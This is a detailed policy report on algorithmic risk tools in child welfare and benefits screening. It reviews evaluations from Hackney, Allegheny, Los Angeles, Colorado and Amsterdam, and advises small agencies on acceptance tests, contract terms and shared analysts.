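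New weights also won't change how staff use a score. A worker who thinks a score of 12 is meaningless will ignore it even if it is calculated better. The agency could express the score as a rate, such as "8 in 100", list what the model leaves out, or let staff see the score earlier in their discussion. Each of these changes could also make staff defer to the score too readily, so the agency should try them on a small scale and watch how staff respond.

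## Is the vendor the problem, or is the outcome hard to predict?

A tool can perform poorly because its supplier did poor work, or because nobody could have predicted the outcome well from the available records. Comparing it with similar work by people who had nothing to sell can help separate these explanations. In England, researchers published the results of one such attempt in September 2020, less than a year after the London borough of Hackney abandoned a commercial system.

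### Hackney's purchase

The software company Xantura designed the Early Help Profiling System to alert social workers to families who might need support before a crisis. It used records of social care referrals, school exclusions, truancy, youth offending, domestic abuse and antisocial behavior. Southwark and Thurrock councils also tried it, according to CYP Now's *Early Help Profiling System*.

Hackney Citizen's *Town Hall drops pilot programme profiling families without their knowledge* (2019) reported that the system cost £361,400 over four years. A London innovation program contributed £91,400, and the council paid the remaining £270,000. The true cost may have been lower, because an earlier Hackney Citizen article, *Hackney Council pays £360k to data firm whose software profiles troubled families*, noted that some of the payments to Xantura might have been for other work.

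The system identified seven children who would benefit from early help and were previously unknown to the council. That comes to about £51,600 per child if all the money went on this system. The council said it took no action in response to the alerts, which ran alongside its usual work, so the pilot could not show whether an alert would help a family.

Hackney stopped using the system because it had not "realised the expected benefits". The council had less data than it expected, and the quality varied. It does not appear to have published how many alerts were right or how many children the system missed, so outsiders can't tell whether a different model would have predicted more accurately from the same records.

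Secrecy made the system harder to judge. Hackney did not tell families that it was using their data this way, and at first it refused to describe the data sets because Xantura considered them commercially sensitive. Xantura later withdrew its objection. Greater openness might have exposed the gaps in the records sooner, but the records would still have been incomplete.

### The same kind of task without a vendor

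What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research center, built models for four councils outside London. Practitioners in each council chose two outcomes to predict. One was whether, after staff closed a child's case without action, the child would return within 12 months and then go onto a child protection plan or into care.

The researchers set their standard before they began, an average precision of 0.65. This measure averages a model's precision over many thresholds, from strict ones that flag few children to loose ones that flag many. None of the 24 models reached it, according to CYP Now's *Machine learning in children’s services* (2021). (Eight outcomes and four designs would make 32 models, and the published summaries do not explain the difference.)

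Community Care's *‘No evidence’ machine learning works well in children’s social care, study finds* reports that on average the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six in ten of their flags were wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 children will have the outcome. A model with those error rates would flag 25 children, 10 correctly and 15 wrongly, and miss 40 of the 50.

*Bad decisions*, a campaign article from Rights for Children, misreported the second figure as a much worse one, saying that the best model had wrongly flagged three out of five children who were not considered in need of help. In the example above, that would mean 570 false alarms instead of 15.

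The 0.65 standard was demanding. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the base rate, and seven of the eight outcomes occurred in only 2 to 7 percent of cases. To meet the standard for one of those seven, a model had to score at least nine times as high as a random ranking. In the example, 40 percent of the flags are right, compared with 5 percent if children were picked at random. That might be good enough for choosing which files to read first, but a social worker who assumed that unflagged children were safe would miss most of the children at risk.

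The researchers also tried adding the text of social workers' reports, which might have captured details missing from the coded records. The added text improved some models and made others worse. Michael Sanders, who ran the center, thought that staff turnover and changes in practice made old text an unreliable guide to new cases. More cases might have improved just over half of the models.

Sanders estimated in *We need to talk about machine learning* that about ten English councils were already using machine learning to identify risky cases. After the study, he told Community Care that anyone who said the technology worked should "transparently publish how effective their models are".

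The test is evidence against blaming most failures on secrecy or the profit motive, because these researchers had neither and their models still performed badly. But their models covered different councils and outcomes from Xantura's model in Hackney, which could have performed better or worse.

### Four variables against thousands

The Fragile Families Challenge was a much larger test of prediction in the United States. Hundreds of researchers competed to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds and their families, including school grades, perseverance and whether the household had suffered material hardship. Salganik and colleagues published the results in 2020.

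The competitors used a long-running survey of more than 4,200 families, with almost 13,000 variables collected between a child's birth and age nine. They submitted 160 models, from conventional statistics to machine learning, and all performed poorly, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The best only modestly outperformed a linear regression with four expert-chosen variables.

The organizers measured performance with R², which compares a model's errors with those from giving everyone the average:

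R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors ÷ sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than predicting the average for every child scores 0. The best score for grades was 0.19 (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*). The typical error was therefore only about 10 percent smaller than if the model had predicted the average, since the square root of 1 − 0.19 is 0.9.

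In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, in case the six had been an unlucky choice. They trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average.

Complex models predicted only slightly better than a regression that used a single variable. Cantrell and colleagues compared each winning model with such a regression and found a median gain in R² of 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of the outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06.

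### Why prediction fails

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey. They divided prediction error into two parts:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(E[Y | X] − f(X))²]

Here Y is a person's outcome, X is the information the model has about them and f(X) is its prediction. The first term on the right is irreducible error, which arises because people with identical records have different outcomes. The second is learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average outcome for people with those records.

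One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 and an actual average of 1.75. He attended an online school and usually worked in the dining room, where his parents could see him. During the term for which his grades were predicted, he worked in the basement and often played video games there. His mother found out and moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered. No record from before his tenth birthday could have shown that he would spend that term in the basement.

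A more skilled vendor can reduce only the learning error. An agency has to change the task to reduce the irreducible error, for example by collecting more relevant information or by predicting the next few months rather than several years.

Researchers disagree about how much of the Challenge's poor result was unavoidable. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possible explanations: social scientists understand child development less well than they thought, the outcomes are inherently unpredictable, or the survey was too small for machine learning. If the survey was too small, an agency with hundreds of thousands of records could do better.

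Cantrell and colleagues add that agencies often predict only weeks or months ahead, which should be easier than predicting six years ahead. But agency files usually contain less about each person than the survey did. A model in use also has to make predictions in later years, when reporting habits and policies may have changed, whereas the survey tests used children from a single generation.

A model with a low R² can still be useful for setting priorities. In testing, 56.9 percent of the children flagged by Los Angeles County's current model entered foster care within two years, compared with 8 percent of the others. If the county used those two percentages as its predictions, the R² would be only about 0.18, roughly the same as the Challenge's best result for grades. The model can't identify which of the flagged children will enter care, but a supervisor with time for only a few extra reviews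 would be much more likely to pick children who will by choosing from its list than by choosing at random.

### Allegheny County's open model

Allegheny County's tool is the best-documented attempt to do this openly. Sixteen organizations answered the county's call for proposals. The county chose the Auckland team for its experience, its concern with ethical issues and its help with putting a model into use, according to *An Overview of the Development, Testing, and Implementation* (Culhane, 2023).

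The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published eight documents about the tool together as *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019). They include *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019), by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, two Stanford researchers who had not built the model. The county acknowledges in its *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) that the researchers' methods were less robust than a randomized trial.

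The same researchers evaluated the second version in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023). They compared about 20,000 children reported between October 2019 and March 2021 with about 31,000 reported before the county had any tool. Staff could choose whether to investigate these reports. For a second comparison, the researchers used reports of abuse as state law defines it. Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate those, so the tool plays no part in the decision.

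| Change from before the tool | Percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Chance that staff investigated a report | about +2 |
| Chance that the county opened a case after investigating | −8 |
| Chance of another report within 180 days, if investigated | −1.2 |
| Chance of another report within 180 days, if not investigated | −1.4 |
| Chance of removal within 180 days, if investigated | −2.7 |

These changes are encouraging, but the county changed other policies at about the same time, and COVID-19 arrived partway through the second period. When schools closed, fewer teachers saw children, so a fall in reports did not necessarily mean that fewer children were in danger. Removals following mandatory investigations also fell, by 1.5 points. If background changes affected both groups equally, only about 1.2 of the 2.7 points could be due to the tool.

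The same problem affects the number of opened cases, which fell even though the county had begun investigating higher-risk children. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince thought policy changes explained at least part of the decline, because it also occurred after the mandatory investigations.

### Race, disability and Allegheny's critics

*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) gives the most detailed figures on race. After the county introduced the tool, the gap between Black and white children in how often staff investigated reports narrowed by 19 percent. Among reports with the same score, the gap narrowed by 2.7 percentage points, or 46 percent.

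The gaps later in the process narrowed even more. The gap in how often the county opened a case after an investigation shrank by 5 to 6 percentage points, or 80 to 90 percent. The gap in removals within three months shrank by 3 percentage points, or 70 percent. The investigators who influenced these decisions did not see the scores, so the tool must have worked by changing which families they visited.

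Two of the three authors disclosed that they had built the tool under contract with the county. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but someone else should reproduce them. The analysis doesn't show whether the narrower gaps made children better off.

The comparison of children with equal scores depends on the tool predicting equally well for both groups, but in the developers' tests the second version predicted slightly less well for Black children. Treating two children with the same score alike may be unfair if their real risks differ.

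Rittenhouse and colleagues discuss a 2022 critique by Cheng and colleagues that drew a different conclusion from the county's data. It compared staff decisions with the decisions the county would have made by following the tool automatically. It concluded that the tool alone would have produced a wider racial gap, and that workers narrowed the gap by disagreeing with some scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant to use the tool without people. Both results can be true, because staff with a tool may treat families more equally than either staff or the tool would alone.

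Staff also appear to use their own judgment. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show some incorrect scores. Another study that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score shown was wrong.

Disability raises a separate concern. In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. The inquiry does not establish that it did. The model draws on records of mental health services, so it may have more data on a parent who uses public treatment than on one who pays a private therapist. Critics could make this argument in detail because the county had published the list of predictors.

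### Two randomized trials

A randomized trial can separate a tool's effect from the effects of other changes, which before-and-after studies can't fully do. One such trial took place in another Colorado county and tested a tool from the center that built Allegheny's. Workers could see scores for only some reports, chosen at random, and the sample was 4,681.

*Better Together?* reports that children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower when the score was available. This figure is especially valuable because it comes from statewide hospital records. An agency's own data might show fewer cases of maltreatment simply because staff had looked less often.

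Workers achieved this by investigating more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health. They did not investigate more families or follow the scores mechanically, and they did not investigate children with high scores more often. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them time looking up a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

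A tool can therefore help even if it is a mediocre predictor. The result is also harder to transfer, because another agency could buy the same model and not get the same discussions. Staff in the trial worked in teams of about five, had clear information about what the model used and were free to ignore the model.

The tool's developers supported the trial, which was part of a wider research program led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Two economists at other universities publicly registered the experiment and wrote the study. The gap in harm between disadvantaged children and others was about half as large with the tool, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Only 4 percent of the sample were Black, so the trial provides little evidence of how the tool would affect a city with a large Black population.

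The score affected high-risk children more directly in the 14-month trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where Baron and colleagues found that these children received more services, were placed in foster care more often and had fewer later reports. Baron told StateScoop that the aim was to nudge supervisors to pay attention to a family, not to tell them to remove a child.

Fewer reports may mean that the extra services worked. More foster care placements could also reduce reports, even if the services did nothing, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbor or teacher might have reported. Hospital records like those used in Colorado could help distinguish these explanations.

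The Northampton model predicts removal, so the extra placements could also make it look more accurate than it is. A random comparison group protects the trial against this error, but the county will lose that protection if it later gives every supervisor the score.

Economists ran the trial to evaluate the effect of giving staff a score, and the abstract does not name the tool's builder. So the trial is good evidence that a score can change decisions, but it can't show whether universities build better models than companies.

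### Los Angeles tries again

After Los Angeles County dropped AURA, it worked with several universities on a very different tool. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues fitted the model to the county's own records from 2016 and 2017, using 292 variables to predict foster care placement within two years. They set aside 25 percent of the investigated reports for testing.

The Los Angeles model flagged 40.8 percent of the children who later entered care. Its AUC was 83 percent, compared with about 76 percent for the second version of Allegheny's model. The Los Angeles model may be better, but the difference in AUC could also arise because the counties have different records and the outcome may be easier to predict in one than in the other.

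More than half of the flags were right, while almost all of AURA's were wrong. Much of that difference comes from the choice of outcome. About 13 percent of investigated children in Los Angeles entered foster care within two years. AURA was designed to predict deaths and other severe incidents, which followed fewer than 1 percent of the reports in its test.

The county also changed what staff do with a flag. Investigations that the model scores in the riskiest 10 percent of new cases receive "enhanced support", meaning closer attention from supervisors and earlier contact with community services. The developers placed this step between the formal decisions in a case so that no decision would depend directly on a score.

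Two other products came with it. One is a nightly report that gathers a family's history, which is slow to find in the state's old case system. The other flags low-risk reports about Black children that staff chose to investigate, so the county can review whether those investigations were necessary.

The evidence of results is much weaker than the documentation of the model. In *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety*, Los Angeles County DCFS announced "significant improvements in child safety" at the three pilot offices between August 2021 and December 2023. It also reported no increase in racial disparities. The announcement does not include how large the improvement was or what the offices were compared with.

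The county worked on the analysis with the Children's Data Network, which had led the model's development. Staff in the pilot offices received the flags, the history reports and new practices together, so even a real improvement might not be due to the predictions. Deaths and near-deaths are also too rare to measure the effect precisely in three offices over less than two and a half years.

Because of these results, the county decided to keep the tool and extend it to three more offices. It could have learned more by choosing those offices at random from a larger group and comparing them with the offices in that group still waiting for the tool.

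### Amsterdam's fair model

Models built with care can also fail. Amsterdam knew what had gone wrong in Rotterdam when it developed Smart Check, a model to help select welfare applications for closer review. City staff left out sensitive characteristics such as nationality, consulted outside experts and tested the model for bias before using it.

Lighthouse Reports and its partners reported in 2025 that an early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants from migrant backgrounds more often than others. The developers adjusted the training data to reduce the difference. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased against other groups, including women and Dutch nationals, and the city abandoned it.

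Vendor secrecy can't explain why Amsterdam's model was unfair. The city's safeguards didn't prevent the problem, but they helped the city find it during a pilot, whereas Rotterdam used its own model for four years.

### Comparing the suppliers

The table brings together the main tools described so far. "None published" means that a test may exist but outsiders can't check it.

| Tool | Supplier | Openness | Local validation | Outside evaluation | Result |
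|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Help Profiling System, Hackney | Company | Low | None published | None published | Dropped after pilot |
| Rapid Safety Feedback, Illinois | Nonprofit and company | Low | None published | None in Illinois; a 2022 study elsewhere | Canceled; no benefit found in the 2022 study |
| AURA, Los Angeles | Company | Formula secret, results public | Yes, by the company | County reportedly could not replicate the results | Dropped before use |
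| Rotterdam fraud model | Company, then city | Low until journalists obtained it | Yes, by the city | Critical outside review; journalists | Suspended |
| What Works models, England | Research center | High | Yes | None; the builders ran the test | None met the standard |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | City | High | Yes, including a live pilot | Journalists | Abandoned |
| Allegheny tool | University team | High | Yes | Two Stanford studies | In use; racial gaps narrowed, safety effect uncertain |
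| Colorado trial | University team | Methods described | Yes | Randomized trial, supported by the builders | Fewer injury admissions |
| Northampton trial | Not named in the abstract | Not stated | Not stated | Randomized trial | More placements and services, fewer later reports |
| Los Angeles risk stratification | University team | High | Yes | None published; builders helped with the analysis | Expanded; safety gains claimed |

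The three successes that make universities look far better than vendors are not independent. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein led the teams in Allegheny and Los Angeles, and Vaithianathan's center built the Colorado tool. Their record is a good reason to consider their models, but it is weaker evidence of what another university would build, just as Eckerd's record is weak evidence of how other vendors would perform.

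The agencies' data differed too. Erin Dalton told StateScoop that Allegheny County has "some of the best integrated data in the country". Illinois could not reliably link investigations of the same household. If the agencies had swapped suppliers, Eckerd might have looked better and the Auckland team worse.

The table also leaves out most of the market, because tools that work without problems attract little scrutiny. Suppose that 100 agencies each buy a tool and 20 of the tools fail. If reporters cover half of the failures and one in 20 of the successes, the public will read about 10 failures and 4 successes. Readers who judge by this coverage will think that about 71 percent of the tools failed, when only 20 percent did.

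The available evidence can also make these tools look better than they are. Vendors have reason to advertise good results but not bad ones, and an agency can let an embarrassing contract expire without announcing it. Researchers may find it easier to publish a trial that worked.

The lack of a published local validation is still only weak evidence that a vendor's tool is poor. If half of all tools were good, and vendors published a local validation for 60 percent of the good ones but only 20 percent of the poor ones, a tool without one would have a one-in-three chance of being good, down from one in two. That would justify asking the vendor for a test, but it wouldn't show that the tool had already failed one.

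So it remains unproven that vendors' black boxes generally underperform. An agency could test this fairly by giving a company and a university team the same records and target outcome, then comparing their models on cases from a later year. The comparison should also include a short formula with four or five variables, because the Fragile Families Challenge suggests that it might predict nearly as well as both models.

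## What can an agency with few analysts do?

An agency can run a small test that compares the vendor's product with a short formula on the agency's own past cases. One analyst can do most of the work, and an agency without an analyst can borrow one. The agency has to plan the test before it signs a contract, because the vendor has little reason to agree to the test afterward.

### Deciding whether to predict anything

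*Considerations for Implementing Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (Roberts, O'Brien and Pecora, 2018) advises leaders to name the problem before they choose a method, because case reviews, interviews or focus groups may suit the problem better than a predictive model. Suppose a director is worried about families who come back after their cases close. A supervisor could read 50 such files in about 100 hours. If 30 of the families had been waiting for drug treatment they never received, the agency needs treatment places more than a predictive tool.

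Even when prediction would help, the agency may not need software. Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall's *Making the Most of Predictive Analytics* (2018) describes how the Illinois child welfare department, which canceled Rapid Safety Feedback, modeled which children were most likely to end up in group care. The department turned the strongest predictors, which included particular behavioral and emotional problems, into written eligibility criteria for a trial of therapeutic foster care. Staff can apply these criteria without a software license or a nightly data feed.

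In a 2018 guide to contracts, Teixeira, Jacobs-Smith and Boyas call this kind of purchase a research project. The supplier needs the records only once, with names removed, and can often work without much help from the agency. A software project needs daily data links, maintenance and regular refitting. An agency with few analysts can buy the research first and stop there if the results are poor. If they are good, it will have to pay again for a working system, because research code can be difficult to turn into one.

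Either kind of project depends on the agency's records. Chadwick Center and Chapin Hall recommend asking front-line staff about data quality, because staff may leave a field blank or use it for something other than its intended purpose. One analyst could list the 50 most important fields and note how often each is blank and when staff fill it in. That might take two weeks, and it would give bidders a more accurate picture of the job.

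### Writing the tender

Teixeira and colleagues want each requirement to be clear and testable. They warn against words such as "assist" and "support" and suggest that the agency and supplier agree on error thresholds before the analysis starts.

The thresholds are easy to get wrong. For a rare outcome, a program can reach 95 percent accuracy by never flagging anyone, yet Teixeira and colleagues call that level of accuracy extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to reach.

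They sensibly prefer to weigh several measures together, but their example shows that two reasonable-sounding figures can come from a bad tool. The tool in the example has 80 percent accuracy and a false positive rate of 15 percent. Suppose an agency gets 10,000 reports and 800 of them, or 8 percent, have the outcome. The tool correctly passes over 7,820 of the other 9,200 families. At 80 percent accuracy it is right 8,000 times in all, so it catches only 180 of the 800. It would miss more than three-quarters of the cases, and about 88 percent of its flags would be wrong.

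Thresholds from other fields can mislead too. In *Choosing a Predictive Analytics Vendor*, Palmer (2018) tells colleges to look for an AUC of at least 75 percent and to suspect an error if it reaches 99 percent. That advice carries over fairly well. Palmer also calls a Brier score below 0.22 solid, but what counts as a good score depends on how common the outcome is. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If half of all students drop out, giving everyone a 50 percent chance scores 0.25, so 0.22 is an improvement. If 8 percent of families have the outcome, giving everyone an 8 percent chance scores about 0.07, which meets Palmer's threshold without distinguishing one family from another.

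A small agency can avoid most of these problems by stating how many flags it can handle. The tender might require the tool to flag 1,000 reports a year and to find more of the outcomes among them than a short formula finds by flagging the same number. Both totals are simple counts, so nobody needs to argue about accuracy.

Open Contracting Partnership (2026), a group that works on public purchasing, recommends buying outcomes, such as a 40 percent cut in the time staff spend on documentation, rather than features. This works for paperwork, but paying a vendor for fewer child deaths would mostly reward luck, because deaths are so rare, and paying for fewer removals could reward leaving children in danger. The agency can instead make payment depend on the tool passing a test.

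The guides differ on what experience bidders should have. Roberts and colleagues would ask for examples of work in child welfare, while Teixeira and colleagues would accept similar work in other fields. An agency with no analyst has good reason to insist on child welfare experience, even though this leaves fewer bidders, because nobody on its staff can explain to a newcomer what the data fields mean.

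### What vendors disclose when asked

Agencies can also require vendors to fill in a standard disclosure form, which costs almost nothing to send. The best-known American one is the *FactSheet for AI Systems* from the GovAI Coalition, a network of state and local governments founded in 2023. On it, vendors state what the system is for, how they trained it and on what data.

The answers often give little information. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure. Twenty-two forms received the lowest of three possible scores for their answers about training data. One vendor reported 90 percent accuracy "based on internal testing" without describing the test.

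These forms were voluntary, many were public, and vendors treated them partly as advertising. The products included chatbots and permit-review tools, so the figures don't show how often vendors of risk models leave out results. A tender gives the agency more power than a voluntary registry, because the agency can reject a bid that leaves an answer blank. But someone still has to judge the answers, and the coalition's own reviewers mainly check whether a form is complete.

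Kuehnert and colleagues found the forms more useful for starting a conversation. If a vendor claims 90 percent accuracy, the agency can ask which cases the vendor tested the tool on, how many of them had the outcome and how many the tool flagged. An employee with no statistical training can ask those questions and notice when the vendor does not answer.

### An acceptance test

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer accepts it and pays in full. To test a risk model, the agency takes reports from a year that nobody used to fit the model and that is long enough ago for the outcomes to be known. It removes the outcomes and gives the vendor the records as they stood on the day of each report. The vendor returns a score for each report, and the agency's analyst matches the scores to the outcomes. The vendor can keep its formula secret during the test.

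The analyst then ranks the same reports using the existing checklist and, separately, a short formula with weights fitted to older cases. The formula has perhaps four variables, such as the child's age, the number of earlier reports, any earlier confirmed finding and any earlier removal.

All three methods must flag the same number of families, because a method that flags more will seem to perform better. That number should come from the checklist, which sorts families into only a few risk levels. If the checklist rates 1,000 of 10,000 families as very high risk, the analyst takes the top 1,000 from each of the other two lists. Suppose 800 of the 10,000 families had the outcome and the results are as follows.

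| Method | Flags | Outcomes found | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Vendor's model | 1,000 | 400 | 50 percent | 40 percent |
| Short formula | 1,000 | 360 | 45 percent | 36 percent |
| Existing checklist | 1,000 | 240 | 30 percent | 24 percent |
| Random choice | 1,000 | 80 | 10 percent | 8 percent |

A vendor that reported only the first and third rows could truthfully say that its model finds 67 percent more cases than the checklist. But the short formula accounts for 120 of the 160 extra cases, and the vendor's model adds the other 40.

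The model's 40-case advantage could be luck, so the analyst should check how far the two lists overlap. If 320 of the outcomes are on both lists, another 80 are only on the vendor's list and 40 are only on the formula's. The margin of error on the difference is about 1.96 × √(80 + 40), or 21, so the model's advantage is probably between 19 and 61 cases.

If the reports cover one year and the model costs $90,000 a year, as Rapid Safety Feedback did after its first payment, each additional case costs $2,250 to find. The figure is lower if the agency would have to pay someone to run the short formula. Finding a case doesn't mean that anyone can help the family, but a director can still compare the $2,250 with what else the money would buy.

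The main burden of the test is preparing the records, and some vendors will refuse to take part. Palmer explains that a trial can require a vendor to do most of its setup work before it has a contract. Palmer suggests asking instead for an analysis from a similar client, but this is a weak substitute for local validation. An agency could offer two finalists a fixed fee to take the test.

### Running the model silently

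A model that passes a test on old records can still fail on new ones, so the next step is to let it score incoming reports for a few months without showing staff the scores. Similarly, the DC Office of Contracting and Procurement's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Procurement Handbook* (2025) tells agencies to explain how they will test a tool under realistic conditions before they deploy it.

The analyst saves each score on the day the report arrives and calculates it again when the records are complete. Suppose the model flags 250 of 2,500 reports on the first run and 250 on the second, but only 200 reports are on both lists. A fifth of the first run's flags therefore depended on late or missing data. The agency can fix the data feed before anyone acts on a wrong score.

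Three months is too short to check a prediction about the next two years, but long enough to see whether flagged families are more likely to have another report within 60 days. The silent period also delays any benefit from the tool while the agency pays for the software.

Running a model silently also raises an ethical objection, because the agency holds a list of high-risk children that nobody is using. New Zealand's minister stopped a trial partly because officials would have scored newborns and then watched what happened. The objection is weaker when the silent period is short, staff still handle every report as usual, and nobody yet knows whether the scores are right. The agency should explain this publicly before it starts.

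### When there are too few cases

The sample in the example was large and the outcome fairly common. Many agencies have neither advantage. The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the number of cases with the outcome, however many reports the agency has in total:

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s) ÷ n)

Here s is the measured sensitivity and n is the number of cases with the outcome. The table uses the 76 percent sensitivity that SAS reported for AURA. The base rate of 0.66 percent is slightly higher than in AURA's test, and the 13 percent is the share of investigated children in Los Angeles who entered foster care within two years.

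| Reports tested | Outcome | Base rate | Cases with the outcome | Margin |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 20,000 | Death or severe injury | 0.66 percent | 132 | 7 points |
| 2,000 | Death or severe injury | 0.66 percent | 13 | 23 points |
| 2,000 | Foster care placement | 13 percent | 260 | 5 points |

With 13 cases, the agency can't tell a model that finds about half of the severe incidents from one that finds nearly all of them. It would need four times as many cases to halve the margin of error. Matching the first row would take ten years of reports, and by then the agency's early records might describe a different population.

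The small agency can still estimate how many flags are wrong. If the model flags 200 of the 2,000 reports and 10 of those flags are right, its measured precision is 5 percent, and its true precision is probably between 3 and 9 percent. If at least nine in ten flags are wrong, the agency may have enough reason to reject the tool for any use more intrusive than reading a file.

Using foster care placement as the target outcome makes the test much more precise, but the test then measures what officials do rather than which children are harmed. Pooling records with nine similar counties keeps the original outcome, but the combined result could hide a county where the model fails. Each county should at least compare its share of flags and its precision with those of the other counties.

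### Contract terms

State contracts rarely deal with these matters. *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (Kim and Kesari, 2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah, and found that 77 percent were boilerplate, 5.3 percent concerned transparency and 2.4 percent concerned fairness and accountability. Counting provisions is a crude measure, since one strong testing clause can matter more than 20 weak ones, but it suggests that an agency that signs the usual contract will not get a test of the tool.

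Several organizations publish clauses that an agency can copy. The GovAI Coalition's *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) describes a ten-provision addendum on subjects including performance, bias, human oversight, incidents and audits. For higher-risk systems in criminal justice, the Council on Criminal Justice (2026) recommends independent validation and written success criteria for a pilot. The European Commission's *Proposal for standard contractual clauses for the procurement of artificial intelligence* (2023) omits acceptance, payment and liability, so a buyer has to attach it to a contract that covers them. Sanchez-Graells called the March 2025 update to these clauses "really minor" in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*.

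An agency with little bargaining power should concentrate on a few terms. Each has a price.

| Term | Likely cost |
|---|---|
| The agency makes the last payment only after the model passes the acceptance test | Bidders charge for the risk of failing |
| The first term is one or two years, and renewal requires a new test | A higher annual price and more negotiations |
| The agency owns the fitted model and the code that prepares the data | Some vendors refuse or charge extra |
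| The agency may publish the test results and show the model to an outside expert in confidence | Fewer bidders |
| The agency may leave on 60 to 90 days' notice | The vendor asks for more money at the start |

Suppose $60,000 of a $200,000 contract depends on the test, and a bidder thinks it has a one-in-five chance of failing. Its expected loss is $12,000, so it may raise its price by about that much. A bidder with a weak model will have to raise its price more or not bid, which helps the agency.

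Teixeira and colleagues warn that needless clauses add to the cost, and that agency staff must be ready to explain each one. The Open Contracting Partnership similarly warns in *Contract clauses* that unrealistic demands can prolong or end negotiations, and that even a strict contract is no guarantee. If the product is standard, the agency may have to accept the vendor's license. It should then compare the license with its own requirements and decide whether it can accept the gaps.

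Short contracts matter because agencies tend to sign long ones. Kim and Kesari found an average length of seven years in a national collection of state AI contracts. Michigan hired Fast Enterprises in 2013 to build an unemployment benefits system, which produced false fraud accusations against more than 34,000 people in two years. The state later replaced it with a Deloitte system under a ten-year contract worth about $78 million. Neither contract had meaningful terms on transparency, bias testing or independent audits. Kim and Kesari argue that such terms could have exposed the problem sooner. That is plausible, but the state would also have had to read the audits and act on them.

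### Running the tool and leaving it

Once staff can see the scores, one named employee should check every month how many families the tool flagged, how many records had missing fields and how often staff overrode the score. This might take half a day.

Having few reports also makes it hard to tell whether a change in the tool's flag rate is due to chance. If the tool usually flags 25 percent of 1,000 monthly reports, a jump to 35 percent almost certainly has a cause. In an agency with 50 reports a month, the same jump could easily be chance, so that agency should combine three or four months of data before it calls the vendor.

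Palmer recommends rebuilding a model at least once a year. Roberts and colleagues are more cautious, because scores that change too often confuse staff and create extra work. In a small agency, refitting a model of a rare outcome every year could make it worse, because the new weights would depend on a dozen or so cases. It is safer to retest the model every year and to refit it on pooled records.

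The agency should prepare to leave a vendor before making the final payment, while the vendor still has a reason to cooperate. The DC Office of Contracting and Procurement suggests asking bidders for a transition plan. Palmer recommends that the contract specify when and in what format the vendor will return the data, because some vendors destroy the cleaned version instead of returning it. The contract should also cover what happens if the vendor closes or another company buys it.

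An agency can test this plan by having an outside analyst score 100 old cases with the delivered model and code, then compare the results with the vendor's. If the scores don't match, the agency does not yet have a working copy. The test takes the analyst a few days.

A 90-day notice period may be too short for a public tender, so the vendor should have to give longer notice than the agency does. Staff also need something to use during the tender. An agency that keeps its checklist up to date can switch the model off the day it finds a serious fault.

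### Borrowing an analyst

None of this requires a full-time data scientist. If an analyst costs $150,000 a year, ten counties could share one, each paying $15,000 for about five weeks of work. Agencies could also get help in other ways, but anyone who might help has their own interests.

| Who helps | Advantage | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| A pooled county team | More cases and a shared cost | The largest county may steer the choice, and the team may defend a tool it recommended |
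| A state unit | Statewide records and the power to refuse a purchase | The state may have chosen the tool, and it may control the county's funding |
| A university partner | Research skills and a reason to publish | Researchers may want the data or a continuing contract, or may be judging their own model |
| An independent auditor | No stake in the model | Whoever pays chooses the auditor, and a harsh one may lose later work |

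The most useful safeguard is to have different people build and test the model. A university team that fits the model should not also run the acceptance test. An auditor should work for the agency rather than the vendor, for a fee that doesn't depend on the result, and the agency should promise in advance to publish the findings.

Teixeira and colleagues include a sample term that would weaken this safeguard by requiring the contractor to get written permission before doing research on the data with outsiders. Protecting case files is a good reason for such a rule, but an agency could also use it to block an embarrassing study. The contract can limit access to the records without letting the agency veto the results.

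Pooling is already common in purchasing. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in the national collection went through NASPO ValuePoint, a program that lets members buy under a contract one state has negotiated. Members could ask that state to negotiate the right for each of them to test the tool on its own cases.

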